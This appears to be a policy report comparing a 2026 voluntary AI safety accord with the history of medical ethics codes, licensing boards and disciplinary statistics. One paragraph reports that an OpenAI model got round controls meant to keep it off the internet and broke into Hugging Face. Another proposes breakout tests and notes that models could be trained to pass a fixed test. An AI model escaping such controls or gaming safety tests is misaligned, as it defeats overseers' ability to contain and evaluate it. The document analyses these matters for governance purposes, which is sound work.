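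Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", but it included no penalty for breaking it. The companies were already taking some of the steps in the accord or had previously promised to. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented it as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

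The administration has since set up the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, to follow up on the accord. It first met in October. The task force commissioned a report on AI risks and asked Emil Michael, one of its vice chairs, to set up a way of reporting incidents (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*).

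On 3 December 2026 the White House published deadlines that the task force had agreed with the six companies. By 31 December each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim" to hold a meeting of the independent board committee. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that these promises remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

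### Could a tribunal find a breach?

The table applies the same questions to three promises in the Joint Commitment, assuming a tribunal could punish companies for breaking it. For the auditor, the table uses the December deadline.

| Promise | Could the tribunal find a breach? | What evidence would it need? | Who could supply it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 | Yes | A dated contract, or proof that none exists | The company, the auditor or the White House task force |
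| Run "robust internal controls", including controls against hacking by models | Yes, if the company had no controls; otherwise only with an agreed standard | Test records, descriptions of the controls, logs of what the models did | Employees, the auditor or the victim of a break-in |
| Have an independent board committee make sure the company fixes any problems | Yes, if there is no committee; rarely, if there is one but it works badly | Minutes, audit reports, records of repairs | Directors, the auditor or employees |

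The promise to hire an auditor is the easiest to enforce because it specifies an action and a date, but it demands very little. A company could sign a contract on 31 December for a narrow review that never ends, and the tribunal would have to find that it had complied. A stronger version would list the records the auditor may see and set a date for a public report.

"Robust" is much harder to judge, because AI developers have fewer settled practices than doctors to measure it against. The signatories have agreed to meet regularly to write standards, which a tribunal might eventually be able to apply.

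The part about hacking looks clearer, since a victim can show that a model got in. But the tribunal would have to decide whether the company had promised a result or only an effort. OpenAI had a mechanism to keep its model off the internet before the Hugging Face break-in, but the model got round it (Deutscher, 2026, *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*). Such a break-in would prove a breach if the company had promised a result, but if it had promised only an effort, the tribunal would still have to decide whether the controls were good enough, much as a patient's death does not prove that the surgeon was careless.

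A company could make this promise enforceable by describing a test. For example, it could commit to giving each new model 1,000 attempts to break out of a specified test environment, publishing the number of successes, and withholding the model if there were any. An investigator could then check the records without deciding what "robust" means. But a fixed test goes out of date, and a company might train its models to pass it without making them safer elsewhere.

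The board committee has no deadline for its task. A company that has left a fault unrepaired for a year can say it is still working on it, and the committee can avoid the duty by deciding that an auditor's finding is not a problem. The December timetable weakens the clause further, because a company that schedules a meeting and then cancels it has still aimed to hold one. Requiring companies, within 60 days of the auditor's report, to either repair each fault or publish a reason for not doing so would close most of these gaps.

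### The case for voluntary pledges

Companies can agree on a pledge much faster than legislators can pass a law. The six signatories went from a one-page accord to promises with specific dates in about nine weeks, while Congress remained deadlocked. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters after the September meeting that advances in technology had helped make an earlier House report on AI legislation obsolete, according to Duball. A statute that prescribed particular safety tests could become obsolete just as quickly.

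Wang and colleagues acknowledge that voluntary measures also let companies try different methods, follow the same approach in several countries and pursue goals other than avoiding legal trouble. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that the Joint Commitment leaves room for innovation, including in safety. But the same freedom allowed four companies to retreat from their promises to pause. A company could keep most of the benefit of flexibility by updating its tests whenever it liked while committing to several months' public notice before weakening any promise.

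Pledges also give critics a public standard to judge companies against, although public criticism is a weak sanction. Wang and colleagues could grade 16 companies only because those companies had made public commitments, and the index's reviewers could object to the retreat on pausing because earlier frameworks had included a promise to pause.

A pledge can also become the basis for a law. The signatories of the Joint Commitment wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. By early December 2026, Congress had three serious bills on frontier AI, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to have advanced models evaluated, and would let the government block dangerous ones. Most AI rules, mandatory or voluntary, are so new that there is little evidence yet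 on whether the mandatory ones work better. To enforce the Joint Commitment itself, lawmakers would first have to replace words such as "robust" with terms a court could apply.

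## How medicine's code of ethics gained legal force

Doctors could once break their profession's written rules about as freely as AI companies can now break safety pledges. From the 1870s on, American states wrote some of those rules into statutes and let licensing boards punish doctors who broke them, though the Hippocratic Oath itself never became law.

### A code backed only by expulsion

The American Medical Association adopted its first code of ethics in 1847. Some of its rules protected patients, such as the duty to warn the public about quack medicines. Others protected doctors' incomes. Wealthy doctors, for example, were not to treat rich patients for free, because this deprived colleagues of fees. Doctors who had a dispute with each other were to take it to a panel of other doctors and keep both the dispute and the decision secret.

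The consultation clause caused the most trouble of any rule in the code. Doctors often called in a second doctor for difficult cases, and the clause barred them from consulting anyone "whose practice is based on an exclusive dogma". It was aimed mainly at homeopaths, who treated patients with extremely diluted doses of substances that cause symptoms like the patient's in healthy people. It also excluded the eclectics, who combined herbal remedies with some conventional ones. Mainstream doctors called themselves "regulars" and all other practitioners "irregulars".

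The AMA had no power over a doctor's right to practise, so it pressured the medical societies. *Enforcing Medical Regulation in the United States 1875 to 1915* (Sandvick, 2008) explains that a society could send delegates to the AMA's national meeting only if it adopted the code and expelled members who used irregular treatments. In 1870 the AMA threatened to exclude the Massachusetts society unless it removed certain members. The society gave in and expelled several prominent doctors, which damaged its reputation and won the homeopaths much public support.

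In *The Status of the Medical Profession in the State of New York* (1883), the New York doctor Piffard described the reasoning behind the clause. Patients were expected to fear trusting a homeopath with a serious illness if the nearest colleague willing to consult with him was many miles away. Instead, people with minor complaints chose the homeopath's mild doses over bleeding and purging, got better, and went back to him with more serious illnesses.

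Piffard also recounts that in 1867 the medical society of Westchester County used the rule to expel a member who had bought sugar globules from a homeopathic pharmacy to help children swallow their medicine. The state society upheld the expulsion. Expelled doctors could join the homeopaths' own society, and Piffard thought the code had strengthened the groups it was meant to weaken.

The clause probably did not protect patients. Homeopathic theory was unsound, but the remedies were too dilute to do much harm, whereas the bleeding and mercury used by regular physicians could kill. A profession that enforces its own idea of good practice also enforces its mistakes, and that risk is greatest in a young field where experts still disagree about what works.

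The AMA softened its code in 1903, a change Cathell (1903) discussed in *Was It Wise for the American Medical Association to Change Its Code of Ethics?* The most likely reason is that the AMA wanted licensing laws more than it wanted to keep the code's consultation clause, which barred regular physicians from consulting with irregulars such as homeopaths and eclectics. Sandvick found that legislators disliked the feud between the two sides and often refused to license anybody while it lasted. Early laws passed only where both sides were willing to compromise. By 1903 regulars in many states had sat on licensing boards with homeopaths and eclectics for years, so a ban on consulting them made little sense.

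### From a society's rules to a statute

American states had licensed doctors before, but not very effectively. Thirteen had some form of licensing by 1830, according to Sandvick, but most of these laws only gave licensed doctors the right to sue for unpaid bills. By 1850, just two states still licensed doctors. *The History of the Federation of State Medical Boards* (2012) partly attributes the collapse to the politics of the time, when many Americans suspected experts of serving their own interests.

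Doctors in New York gave people grounds for that suspicion. County medical societies there could stop a newcomer from practising, and in about 1842 the Orange County society used this power against a doctor with homeopathic leanings. According to Piffard, the doctor's friends went to the legislature, which in 1844 took the power away and let practically anyone practise medicine. The law stayed that way for thirty years.

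Fifteen states passed new laws in the 1870s. Some only required doctors to register a diploma with a county clerk, and these achieved little. One clerk in New Jersey registered a man based on a Russian document the clerk could not read. Other states set up a board of doctors who could judge whether a diploma was worth anything.

The Illinois act of 1877 was the most influential of these laws. Its board could reject diplomas from medical schools that were not in "good standing" and could decide what that meant. Applicants without an acceptable diploma had to pass an examination, unless they had already practised in the state for ten years. When the law took effect, Illinois had about 7,400 doctors, of whom 48.6% had graduated from a medical school. Ten years later it had 6,135, of whom 89.2% were graduates. Some of the non-graduates had left Illinois, and Oregon adopted a similar law in 1889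 largely to drive out doctors who had failed to qualify elsewhere.

The Illinois board also wanted to discipline doctors who already had licences, and it took its standards from the medical societies, which had been expelling members for years. By 1880 it regarded fraud, practising under a false name and deceptive advertising as unprofessional conduct. That February it revoked the licence of Lucas Williams, who practised as "Dr. Lucas". Williams was 24 but advertised more than twenty years of experience and claimed to have permanently cured every patient.

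About a month later Williams set up "Dr. Lucas's Private Dispensary" as a company and went on treating patients. The board had no power over the company, because Williams had formed it under a different law. Williams was convicted of practising without a licence, but in 1885 an Illinois appeal court ruled that the board had never had the power to revoke his licence. The court held that the 1877 act allowed the board to check a graduate's diploma and identity, and that the board's power was "exhausted and forever gone" once it had issued a licence. The judge was especially troubled that Williams could appeal only to the board that had punished him.

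The board had a set of rules and could revoke licences, but no statute clearly allowed it to revoke a licence for breaking those rules. The legislature passed such a statute in 1887, listing the board's powers and letting doctors appeal to the governor. Indiana later allowed appeals to the courts, and its licensing law survived a challenge in 1898.

Even before the ruling, revocation was rare. In its first ten years the Illinois board received more than 2,000 complaints and revoked 41 licences for misconduct, six of which it later restored. The board wasn't necessarily lenient, because it lacked the money and staff to investigate every complaint and found that many of the complaints doctors made against their competitors were unreliable.

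Other states were slow to follow. Sandvick counts nine with a legal code of conduct for doctors before 1890 and another 24 that acquired one during the 1890s. But *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health* (2022), a history column in the *Journal of Medical Regulation*, reports that nearly half of boards still could not revoke a licence in the early twentieth century. The two counts are hard to reconcile, though some of the codes may only have helped boards decide whom to license. Virginia's board could not revoke a licence until after 1910, nearly 25 years after the state created the board, according to the second part of *The History of the Federation of State Medical Boards* (2012). Many people still thought misconduct was a matter for the medical societies.

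### Dent, Hawker and the right to practise

Doctors who lost out under the new laws argued that the laws were unconstitutional. The most important of these cases came from West Virginia, where a doctor named James Reeves had lobbied for a licensing law and then served on the board that applied it. The state offered three routes to a certificate:

- a diploma from a "reputable" medical college;
- ten years of continuous practice in the state before 8 March 1881;
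- an examination by the board.

Anyone who practised without a certificate faced a fine of $50 to $500, up to a year in jail, or both. Most existing doctors had no trouble getting a certificate. The Neal Museum's *James Reeves and the Professionalization of Medicine* reports that the board issued 843 certificates in 1881, when the latest census had counted 939 physicians in the state.

Frank Dent had practised in Newburg since 1876, which was too short a time to qualify by the second route. He had a diploma from an eclectic college in Cincinnati, but the board did not consider the college reputable. He kept practising without a certificate, and a court fined him $50. His lawyer argued that a doctor's practice was a form of property, and that the state had taken it without the due process the Constitution guarantees.

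The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this argument in *Dent v. West Virginia* in January 1889. The justices agreed that the right to continue in a profession can be very valuable and that a state may not take it away arbitrarily. But they held that a state may set conditions to protect the public from ignorance and fraud, however strict, if the conditions are relevant to the work and people can meet them through reasonable study. The Court reasoned that medicine needs such conditions because anyone may need a doctor, but few people can judge whether a doctor is competent, so they have to rely on the licence.

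The same reason could justify licensing AI engineers, but the Court's test would be harder to apply to them. A state would first have to decide what an engineer must know to build models safely.

Medicine was not very effective in 1889. *Finding Historical Context in Medical Regulation* (Johnson, 2019) cites the historian James Mohr, who thinks the Court went along with a "policy wager" by letting states require doctors to have a scientific education, in the expectation that patients would benefit once the science improved.

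In *Hawker v. New York* (1898), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a doctor's past conduct, which has more to do with keeping promises than the medical knowledge at issue in *Dent*. In 1878, a New York court had convicted Hawker of performing an abortion and sentenced him to ten years in prison. In the 1890s the state made it a crime for anyone with a felony conviction to practise medicine. Hawker treated a patient in 1896, and a court fined him $250. He argued that the state was punishing him a second time, under a law that had not existed when he committed the original offence.

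The majority disagreed, holding that New York was setting a qualification for doctors rather than adding to Hawker's sentence, and that "character is as important a qualification as knowledge". The court said the state could treat a conviction as conclusive proof of bad character, even though some offenders reform. The ruling made it easy for a legislature to bar people with a criminal record from practicing. It left state courts to decide how a board should judge a doctor who had broken no criminal law.

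State courts sometimes overruled the boards. In 1893 Montana's board revoked the licence of Edwin Kellogg, a doctor who had disposed of the remains after a patient's miscarriage and then refused to identify her at an inquest. The board was punishing him partly for keeping a patient's confidence, which is one of the oldest promises in medicine. The state's supreme court found neither the disposal nor the refusal dishonourable.

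### "Infamous conduct" in Britain

Britain gave one national body the power to discipline doctors before most American states had a medical board. The *Medical Act 1858* created what is now the General Medical Council (GMC) to keep a register of qualified doctors. The Council could remove doctors from the register if they had a criminal conviction or if it judged them guilty of "infamous conduct in any professional respect". The Act came into force in October 1858, and by June 1860 the Council had received its first request for an inquiry, according to *Development of ethical guidance for medical practitioners by the General Medical Council*.

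Parliament did not define "infamous conduct", so the Council had to work out what it meant case by case. This shows that a profession can enforce a vague rule if it has a tribunal with the authority to interpret it. The word "robust" in the Joint Commitment might acquire a meaning in the same way. But people may not find out what the rule forbids until the tribunal punishes somebody. The phrase was still the law in 1970, when the General Medical Council (1970) explained in a pamphlet that it could rarely advise doctors on particular situations, because it might later have to judge them. The Council now has an express power to advise doctors on standards of conduct, standards of performance and medical ethics, under the part of the Medical Act 1983 headed *Fitness to Practise and Medical Ethics* (as it stood in 2007).

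The 1858 Act barred the Council from removing doctors for adopting any theory of medicine or surgery (*Medical Act, 1858*, Irish Statute Book). In law, at least, this protected homeopaths with recognised qualifications from the kind of purge that the AMA demanded in Massachusetts. But *The Fight Against Medical Heterodoxy*, a 2026 conference paper about the Council's dealings with the unorthodox doctor T. R. Allinson in 1892, suggests that the term "infamous conduct" was vague enough to use as a political weapon.

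British doctors also waited much longer for a right of appeal, which Illinois introduced after ten years. They gained it only with the Medical Act 1950, according to the Health Foundation, a British health charity.

### Legislatures choose what goes into the code

Medical boards enforce statutes, not the Hippocratic Oath or the profession's code of ethics. A rule from an association's code is enforceable only if the legislature has put it into law or a board with the legal power to do so has adopted it.

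Washington State's law of 1890, which the Supreme Court quoted in *Hawker*, shows what one legislature chose. It defined unprofessional or dishonourable conduct as any of the following:

- taking part in a criminal abortion;
- paying touts to bring in patients;
- charging a fee on the promise of curing an obviously incurable disease;
- deliberately betraying a professional secret;
- making false or improbable claims in advertisements;
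- advertising medicines to regulate or restore menstruation;
- committing a crime of "moral turpitude", meaning a seriously immoral one;
- being habitually drunk.

The list keeps the old duty of confidentiality but has nothing about consulting homeopaths or giving rich patients free treatment. Most items describe acts that a witness or a document could prove.

Abortion is the clearest example of legislatures deciding which rules are enforceable. The classical oath forbade one method of abortion, but American law was long more permissive, and information about how to end a pregnancy circulated openly in the early nineteenth century. Between 1860 and 1880, 13 states outlawed abortion and another 21 tightened existing laws. By 1918, 34 states explicitly allowed a board to revoke a doctor's licence over abortion, according to *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health*.

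Boards used this power. Between 1921 and 1931 California's board opened a little over 1,000 disciplinary cases and imposed 208 sanctions, 42 of them for abortion or an "illegal operation". According to the column, boards across the country seem to have acted mostly after an arrest or conviction, rather than on complaints made directly to them. Abortion remained a frequent reason for revocation until 1973, when the Supreme Court recognised a constitutional right to it in *Roe v. Wade*. Since the Court overturned that decision in 2022, boards have had to prepare for such cases again. Doctors who swore the same oath in 1920, 1980 and 2023 could therefore have faced different consequences for the same operation.

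Legislatures can also authorize discipline for conduct outside medicine. The New York statute at issue in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Barsky v. Board of Regents* (1954) allowed the state to discipline a doctor convicted of any crime, even one unrelated to patients.

Likewise, if lawmakers gave a board power over AI engineers, the board would enforce whatever the statute contained. The statute might omit much of what the companies had pledged and include rules that no company had agreed to.

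### Protecting patients or excluding rivals

Doctors campaigning for licensing argued that it would protect patients, and they had good evidence of danger. In *The Legislative Control of Medical Practice*, the Massachusetts Medical Society complained that anyone in the state could become a physician by claiming to be one. Untrained practitioners did not recognise diphtheria or scarlet fever, so they let them spread. In Illinois, a barber named Lambrecht obtained a licence with a dead man's diploma and killed a woman and her child during a botched delivery. Applicants there submitted as many as 400 bogus diplomas soon after the state's 1877 licensing law took effect.

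The AMA expected licensing to improve care, but also to limit competition from irregular practitioners and reduce the total number of doctors. Sandvick concludes that the reformers clearly wanted both better care and less competition.

Neither motive explains everything the doctors did. If they had cared only about patients, they would hardly have accepted an exemption for anyone with ten years' practice, which protected some of the worst doctors in the state. Examination pass rates of 80 to 90% were also common, and the regulars could have set harder examinations if they had wanted only to exclude rivals. With that aim alone, they would not have shared power with the homeopaths, their most threatening competitors.

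Sandvick's own explanation fits the evidence better. Regulars, homeopaths and eclectics all had societies, journals and schools, and they joined forces against less organised healers. Osteopaths, who treated disease by manipulating the body, faced prosecution in the 1890s. They then organised, lobbied legislators and won their own licences. Midwives never built a comparable lobby and had no seats on the boards. In 1914, 30 of the Ohio board's 56 prosecutions were for illegal midwifery. Massachusetts convicted the midwife Hanna Porn and then tried her nine more times before she died in 1913.

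These prosecutions are better evidence of who had political influence than of who was dangerous. But a law that doctors wanted partly for selfish reasons could still have made patients safer, and we cannot tell from their motives whether it did.

Governments had their own reasons for acting. In Britain, the state needed qualified doctors for public health work and the workhouses that housed the poor, according to *A Short History of British Medical Ethics*.

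### What made licensing possible

American doctors succeeded in getting licensing laws passed in the late nineteenth century partly because they had an organised lobby. Sandvick finds it inconceivable that these laws would have passed without the medical societies. Even so, persuading legislators could take decades. Oregon's doctors campaigned for about 25 years and finally paid a legislator $200 to promote their bill.

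Doctors also had to stop fighting among themselves, or at least accept laws that favoured no side. The Texas constitution forbade any law that favoured one school of medicine, so the state tested all new doctors by examination. AI researchers also disagree about which dangers matter most and which safety methods work, and a licensing law that appeared to favour one camp could meet the same resistance.

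The power to license had to belong to the state. A Kansas law of 1879 let three private medical societies, one for each main school of medical thought, appoint the examiners and keep the fees. Applicants rejected by one board could apply to another. The state's attorney general challenged the law, and the court struck it down because the legislature could not give public powers to a private body. Kansas did not pass another licensing act for more than twenty years. An AI industry group that wanted to license engineers itself might face a similar legal challenge in some states.

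Early licensing boards were short of the money and willing prosecutors they needed to enforce the law. Many depended on fees from applicants, and boards usually had to rely on local prosecutors, who might have no interest in their cases. Indiana's board hired a private law firm, which reported prosecuting 27 people in its first year. Eleven of the cases succeeded, and the convictions brought fines of only $25 each. Oregon's board complained that juries would not convict illegal practitioners even under a good law.

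Finally, the reformers had to win over the doctors who were already practising. To get their backing in the legislature, medical societies supported exemptions for older doctors, which courts usually upheld on the ground that experience made up for the lack of a degree. As a result, the new standards took a generation to reach everyone. AI engineers might well demand a similar exemption, but a generation is a long time in AI. The most experienced engineers are also the ones now building the most powerful models, so exempting them would leave out many of the people the licence was meant to restrain.

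## How a complaint against a doctor leads to a sanction

Medical boards today have far more money and staff than the early Illinois board, but they still close most complaints without punishing anyone. California's board licenses more doctors than any other and publishes detailed figures, so it is a good place to follow a case.

### Complaint and triage

Suppose a patient in California nearly dies of an infection after an operation and believes the surgeon ignored the warning signs. The patient can complain to the Medical Board of California. According to the board's *Annual Report 2024-2025* (2025), members of the public made 6,265 of the 9,707 complaints about doctors that the board received in the year to June 2025. Other licence holders and professional societies made only 109.

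However, doctors surveyed in 2024 by Medscape, a medical news site, attributed 24% of board investigations to other doctors and 34% to patients and their families (Becker's ASC, *25% of physicians have faced a medical board investigation at least once*). Some doctors may complain anonymously, and some of those investigated may be guessing who reported them.

In California, insurers must tell the board about malpractice settlements, and hospitals must tell it when they discipline a doctor for medical reasons. If the hospital in this example barred the surgeon from operating, the board would hear about it even if the patient never complained. Such a report doesn't guarantee a charge. Of the 127 reports of this kind that the board received in 2024-25, it had closed 41 by the end of the year and filed a charge over one. The rest were still pending.

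The board's complaint unit reads every complaint first. When a complaint concerns treatment, the unit collects the medical records and pays a doctor $75 an hour to judge whether the case needs a formal investigation. Since January 2025, it has also offered the patients in these cases an interview.

Most cases end here. The unit dealt with 8,789 complaints in 2024-25 and closed 7,584 of them, or 86%. It sent 1,012 to investigators and passed on 193 for a possible citation and fine. The main reasons for closing a complaint were:

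- the evidence was insufficient (1,601);
- the board had no jurisdiction, for example because the complaint was really about a health plan (1,586);
- the doctor had not broken any rule (1,489);
- the person who complained stopped responding (1,439).

The last group includes complaints from patients who never authorised the board to obtain their medical records. Most of the others were duplicates or contained too little information to pursue.

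Regulators can mistakenly close a valid complaint. In 2010 a nurse told the Michigan authorities that the cancer doctor Farid Fata was giving patients chemotherapy they did not need. The state replied a year later that it had found no wrongdoing. Fata continued to harm patients until federal agents arrested him in 2013, and a court later sentenced him to 45 years in prison.

### Investigation, charge and hearing

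If the complaint about the surgeon passes triage, an investigator gathers records and interviews witnesses. An expert reviewer then assesses whether the surgeon met the standard of care. In California, these reviewers should be board-certified doctors who practise full-time in the state, have no past discipline or current complaints against them, and are willing to testify.

Investigators then refer cases to the state Attorney General's lawyers, who can decline a case or file a formal charge, called an accusation in California, on the board's behalf. In 2024-25, investigators referred 445 cases and the lawyers filed 239 accusations. Part of the gap was a backlog, with 141 completed investigations waiting for a charge at the end of the year, up from 81 a year earlier.

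Few doctors escape a sanction once the state has charged them. That year, ten accusations were dismissed and the state withdrew six, while about 300 cases ended in some form of discipline. Most doctors who avoid a sanction therefore do so before they are charged, through decisions that staff make in private.

Many doctors settle by accepting a sanction or surrendering their licence, which saves both sides a hearing. In 2024-25, 60 Californian doctors surrendered their licences and the board revoked 24 licences, not counting doctors who were already on probation. The board has good reason to settle, because lawyers and hearings accounted for 26% of its spending.

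If the surgeon contests the charge, an administrative law judge from a separate state office hears the evidence and proposes a decision, which a panel of board members can adopt or change. California requires "clear and convincing" evidence to discipline a doctor, a lower standard than criminal courts use. Many other states require only that the charge be more likely true than not. If two experts disagree about the surgeon's decision and the one who faults it is slightly more persuasive, that could be enough to discipline the surgeon in those states but not in California.

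Boards usually publish the result. The Texas Medical Board (2026) disciplined 18 doctors at its June meeting, many under agreed orders, and listed each doctor's name, licence number and city. Boards also have to report disciplinary actions to the National Practitioner Data Bank, a federal database. Hospitals must check it before giving a doctor a staff post, but the public can't look up individual doctors in it, according to Oshel and Steinbrook's *Ranking of the Rate of State Medical Boards’ Serious Disciplinary Actions, 2021-2023*. A disciplined doctor can then ask a court to overturn the board's decision.

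Cases that go through the Attorney General's office take an average of 3.1 years, according to the Medical Board of California's *Enforcement Program Summary* (2026). The surgeon would normally keep operating during that time. If waiting looked too dangerous, the board could seek an interim suspension, and it obtained 30 in 2024-25.

### From reprimand to revocation

The table shows the main penalties in order of severity, with the number California's board recorded in the year to June 2026.

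| Outcome | What it means for the doctor | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Citation and fine | Pays a penalty and keeps practising | 609 |
| Public reprimand | Receives a public warning and keeps practising | 118 |
| Probation | Practises under monitoring and must meet conditions | 121 |
| Probation with suspension | Stops practising for a period, then works under monitoring | 3 |
| Surrender | Gives up the licence in place of a charge or while one is pending | 90 |
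| Revocation | Loses the licence | 40 |

Most of the 609 citations were for paperwork, with 569 arising from an audit of doctors' continuing education. The FSMB explains that boards can also restrict a licence, for instance by removing the right to prescribe drugs.

Probation is the most common penalty that affects how a Californian doctor works. But Oshel and Steinbrook, who wrote their ranking for the consumer group Public Citizen, do not count it as serious discipline. They argue that boards can't enforce most of the conditions, such as having a chaperone present at intimate examinations, and that the conditions often make little difference to a doctor's practice. California's board can still order doctors who break their probation to stop practising, and it did so to seven doctors between April and June 2026.

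A doctor whose licence is revoked can petition to get it back. California's board granted four such petitions in 2024-25 and denied one.

### Britain's separate tribunal

In Britain, the General Medical Council (GMC) initially handles a complaint much as California's board does. Staff decide, without telling the doctor, whether a concern is serious enough to investigate. If they are unsure, they make a limited provisional enquiry, for example by obtaining one missing record.

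After a full investigation, two case examiners, a doctor and a layperson, decide whether to close the case, give advice, issue a warning, agree restrictions with the doctor (called "undertakings") or send the case to a tribunal. They made 679 decisions in 2025 and took no action in 309, according to the General Medical Council's *Concerns about fitness to practise* (2026). They sent 184 cases to a tribunal. A doctor who rejects a warning can have a hearing before a committee, which upheld seven warnings that year and took no action in six other cases.

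In a contested case, only a tribunal can strike a doctor off. The tribunal is run by the Medical Practitioners Tribunal Service, which operates separately from the GMC's investigators. It hears both sides and decides whether the doctor's fitness to practise is "impaired". If it is, the tribunal chooses the sanction. British tribunals apply the lower standard of proof, so they need only find the facts more likely true than not.

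The separation is meant to stop an organisation from judging its own case. Investigators who have spent two years building a case may struggle to see its weaknesses, and a doctor has little reason to trust a verdict from the people who brought the charge. The judge in the Lucas Williams case had a similar worry about the Illinois board. California also separates the roles, but less completely, because board members make the final decision.

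British tribunals sometimes disagree with the General Medical Council (GMC). According to the GMC's *GMC publishes fitness to practise data for doctors*, in 2025 they found that 34 doctors' fitness to practise was not impaired and that 124 doctors' was. They struck off 48 doctors, suspended 68 and put conditions on seven. A separate type of tribunal, which can restrict a doctor while an investigation continues, imposed 55 suspensions and 229 sets of conditions.

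Either side can appeal to the courts, so the GMC can challenge a sanction it considers too lenient. Ministers agreed in 2018 to remove that power, but Pulse, a magazine for British family doctors, reports that the change has been delayed for years. The MDU, which defends doctors in disciplinary cases, complains that the cases take close to two years and that 180 have been open for at least three.

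### The funnel per 1,000 doctors

Dividing each year's figures by the number of licensed doctors shows how quickly the numbers shrink. California had 155,303 licensed doctors in 2024-25, and the GMC had 410,566 on its register in 2025.

| Stage | California, number | California, per 1,000 doctors | UK, number | UK, per 1,000 doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints or concerns | 9,707 | 62.5 | 13,465 | 32.8 |
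| Sent to full investigation | 1,012 | 6.5 | 997 | 2.4 |
| Formal charge (California) or tribunal hearing (UK) | 239 | 1.5 | 160 | 0.4 |
| Formal sanction or warning | 364 | 2.3 | 304 | 0.7 |
| Revocation or striking off | 38 | 0.24 | 48 | 0.12 |

California's board revoked one licence for about every 255 complaints it received, and the UK struck off one doctor for about every 280 concerns. Another 88 Californian doctors surrendered their licences, so 126 lost them in total, or 0.8 per 1,000 doctors. In the UK, case examiners let another 25 doctors under investigation leave the register voluntarily.

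California's sanctions outnumber its charges partly because they include penalties for breaking probation and conditional licences for new applicants. The rows also cover different groups of doctors, since a doctor who lost a licence in 2025 probably faced a complaint in 2022 or earlier. This delay may help explain why complaints in California rose 24% in 2025-26, to 12,047, while revocations hardly changed.

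The two countries are not directly comparable. British employers can handle many problems locally, and the GMC referred 291 concerns back to employers in 2025. British tribunals also suspend doctors far more often than California's board does.

These yearly rates are low, but they add up over a career. At 6.5 investigations per 1,000 doctors a year, 1,000 Californian doctors would face about 230 investigations in 35 years. That fits Medscape's finding that nearly one in four doctors had been through at least one, although some respondents may have counted a complaint that never reached an investigator.

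The *FSMB Census of Licensed Physicians in the United States, 2024* (2025) counted 1,082,187 licensed doctors. State boards together take about 8,000 disciplinary actions a year, according to FSMB figures quoted in MDLinx's *4 common reasons doctors get disciplined by state medical boards*. That is about 7.4 actions per 1,000 doctors, but one doctor can receive several actions, and some actions are minor.

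Oshel and Steinbrook counted only actions that clearly limited a doctor's ability to practise, such as revocations, suspensions, restrictions and surrenders. Boards took 1,489 of these actions in 2017 and 1,196 in 2023. From 2021 to 2023, they averaged 0.81 a year per 1,000 licences. The rate per doctor is somewhat higher, because many doctors hold licences in several states.

The likelihood of a sanction depends heavily on the state. Ohio's board took 1.82 serious actions per 1,000 licences a year, against 0.17 in neighbouring Indiana. Oshel and Steinbrook see no reason to think that Ohio's doctors behave eleven times worse, so they attribute the gap to the boards. The boards probably do account for most of it, but the federal data are incomplete. They show no serious actions by Pennsylvania's main medical board in 2023, whereas the Pennsylvania Department of State lists five revocations,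 17 suspensions and 11 surrenders for that year. Some of those may have involved other professions that the board licenses, but the state may also have failed to report some of its discipline.

Nobody knows what the right rate would be. A federal study cited by Oshel and Steinbrook estimated that 59,000 Medicare patients in hospital suffered preventable harm in one month of 2008, and that almost half of these cases involved substandard care. Many were surely honest mistakes that don't justify taking away a licence. Still, the number is so much larger than the 1,196 serious actions in 2023 that boards must miss some dangerous doctors.

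### What boards punish

Boards punish a good deal of conduct that has little to do with treating patients. The examples in Sawicki's *Character, Competence, and the Principles of Medical Discipline* (2010) include tax fraud, possession of marijuana for personal use and soliciting sex in a public toilet. Nevada disciplined a chiropractor who had killed a man by shoving him at a car wash. Sawicki also cites a 1993 study of medical boards, which concluded that most disciplinary actions did not focus directly on clinical competence.

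Sawicki does not defend such behaviour, but argues that boards should concentrate on doctors whose misconduct is closely linked to their medical work, because boards have few resources and exist to protect patients.

Money may be one reason they don't. A board that disciplines a doctor after a criminal conviction can rely on what the court has already established, but a case about poor treatment needs records and experts. In 2025-26, California's main investigation unit took an average of 263 days to investigate a case about a conviction, 450 for gross negligence and 602 for inappropriate prescribing. The board's smaller investigation office sent 38 cases to the Attorney General between April and June 2026, including 21 about convictions and eight about malpractice.

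The reply to Sawicki is that a doctor's conduct outside work can show whether patients should trust them. In 1958 Washington State's courts upheld a doctor's suspension for tax evasion. In 1999 a federal appeals court accepted that paying taxes and child support is part of moral character, and so bears on fitness to practise. British law goes further by making public confidence in the profession a reason for discipline, so a tribunal can act even if the doctor's patients are safe.

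This reply is stronger in some cases than in others. One Californian doctor invented an insurance company and claimed to hold a malpractice policy from it. Patients rely on doctors to be honest about such things, and anyone the doctor injured might have found no insurer to pay them. Possessing marijuana for personal use less clearly endangers patients, unless the doctor also uses it at work.

Boards now seem to spend more of their effort on medical care than Sawicki's examples imply. Of the 364 actions California's board took in 2024-25, 136 were for negligence or incompetence and 41 were for inappropriate prescribing, together 49% of the total. Another 41 concerned doctors' own abuse of drugs or alcohol, and 21 concerned sexual misconduct. Only 12 were for criminal convictions, although the board may have counted some drink-driving cases under alcohol abuse. Half of the Texas orders in June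 2026 were about the standard of care, and the North Carolina Medical Board's *2025 Annual Report* also lists poor care as the leading cause of adverse actions.

In Britain, more than 90% of tribunal cases against doctors in 2025 involved misconduct, criminal convictions or both. "Misconduct" can cover reckless treatment as well as dishonesty, so the figure does not show how many cases involved dishonesty.

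### What the process depends on

Medical discipline usually starts with an identifiable patient. The patient in the example knows something went wrong and has a reason to complain, as do relatives if a patient dies. If the patient loses interest, the case often ends, as it did for the 1,439 Californians who stopped responding.

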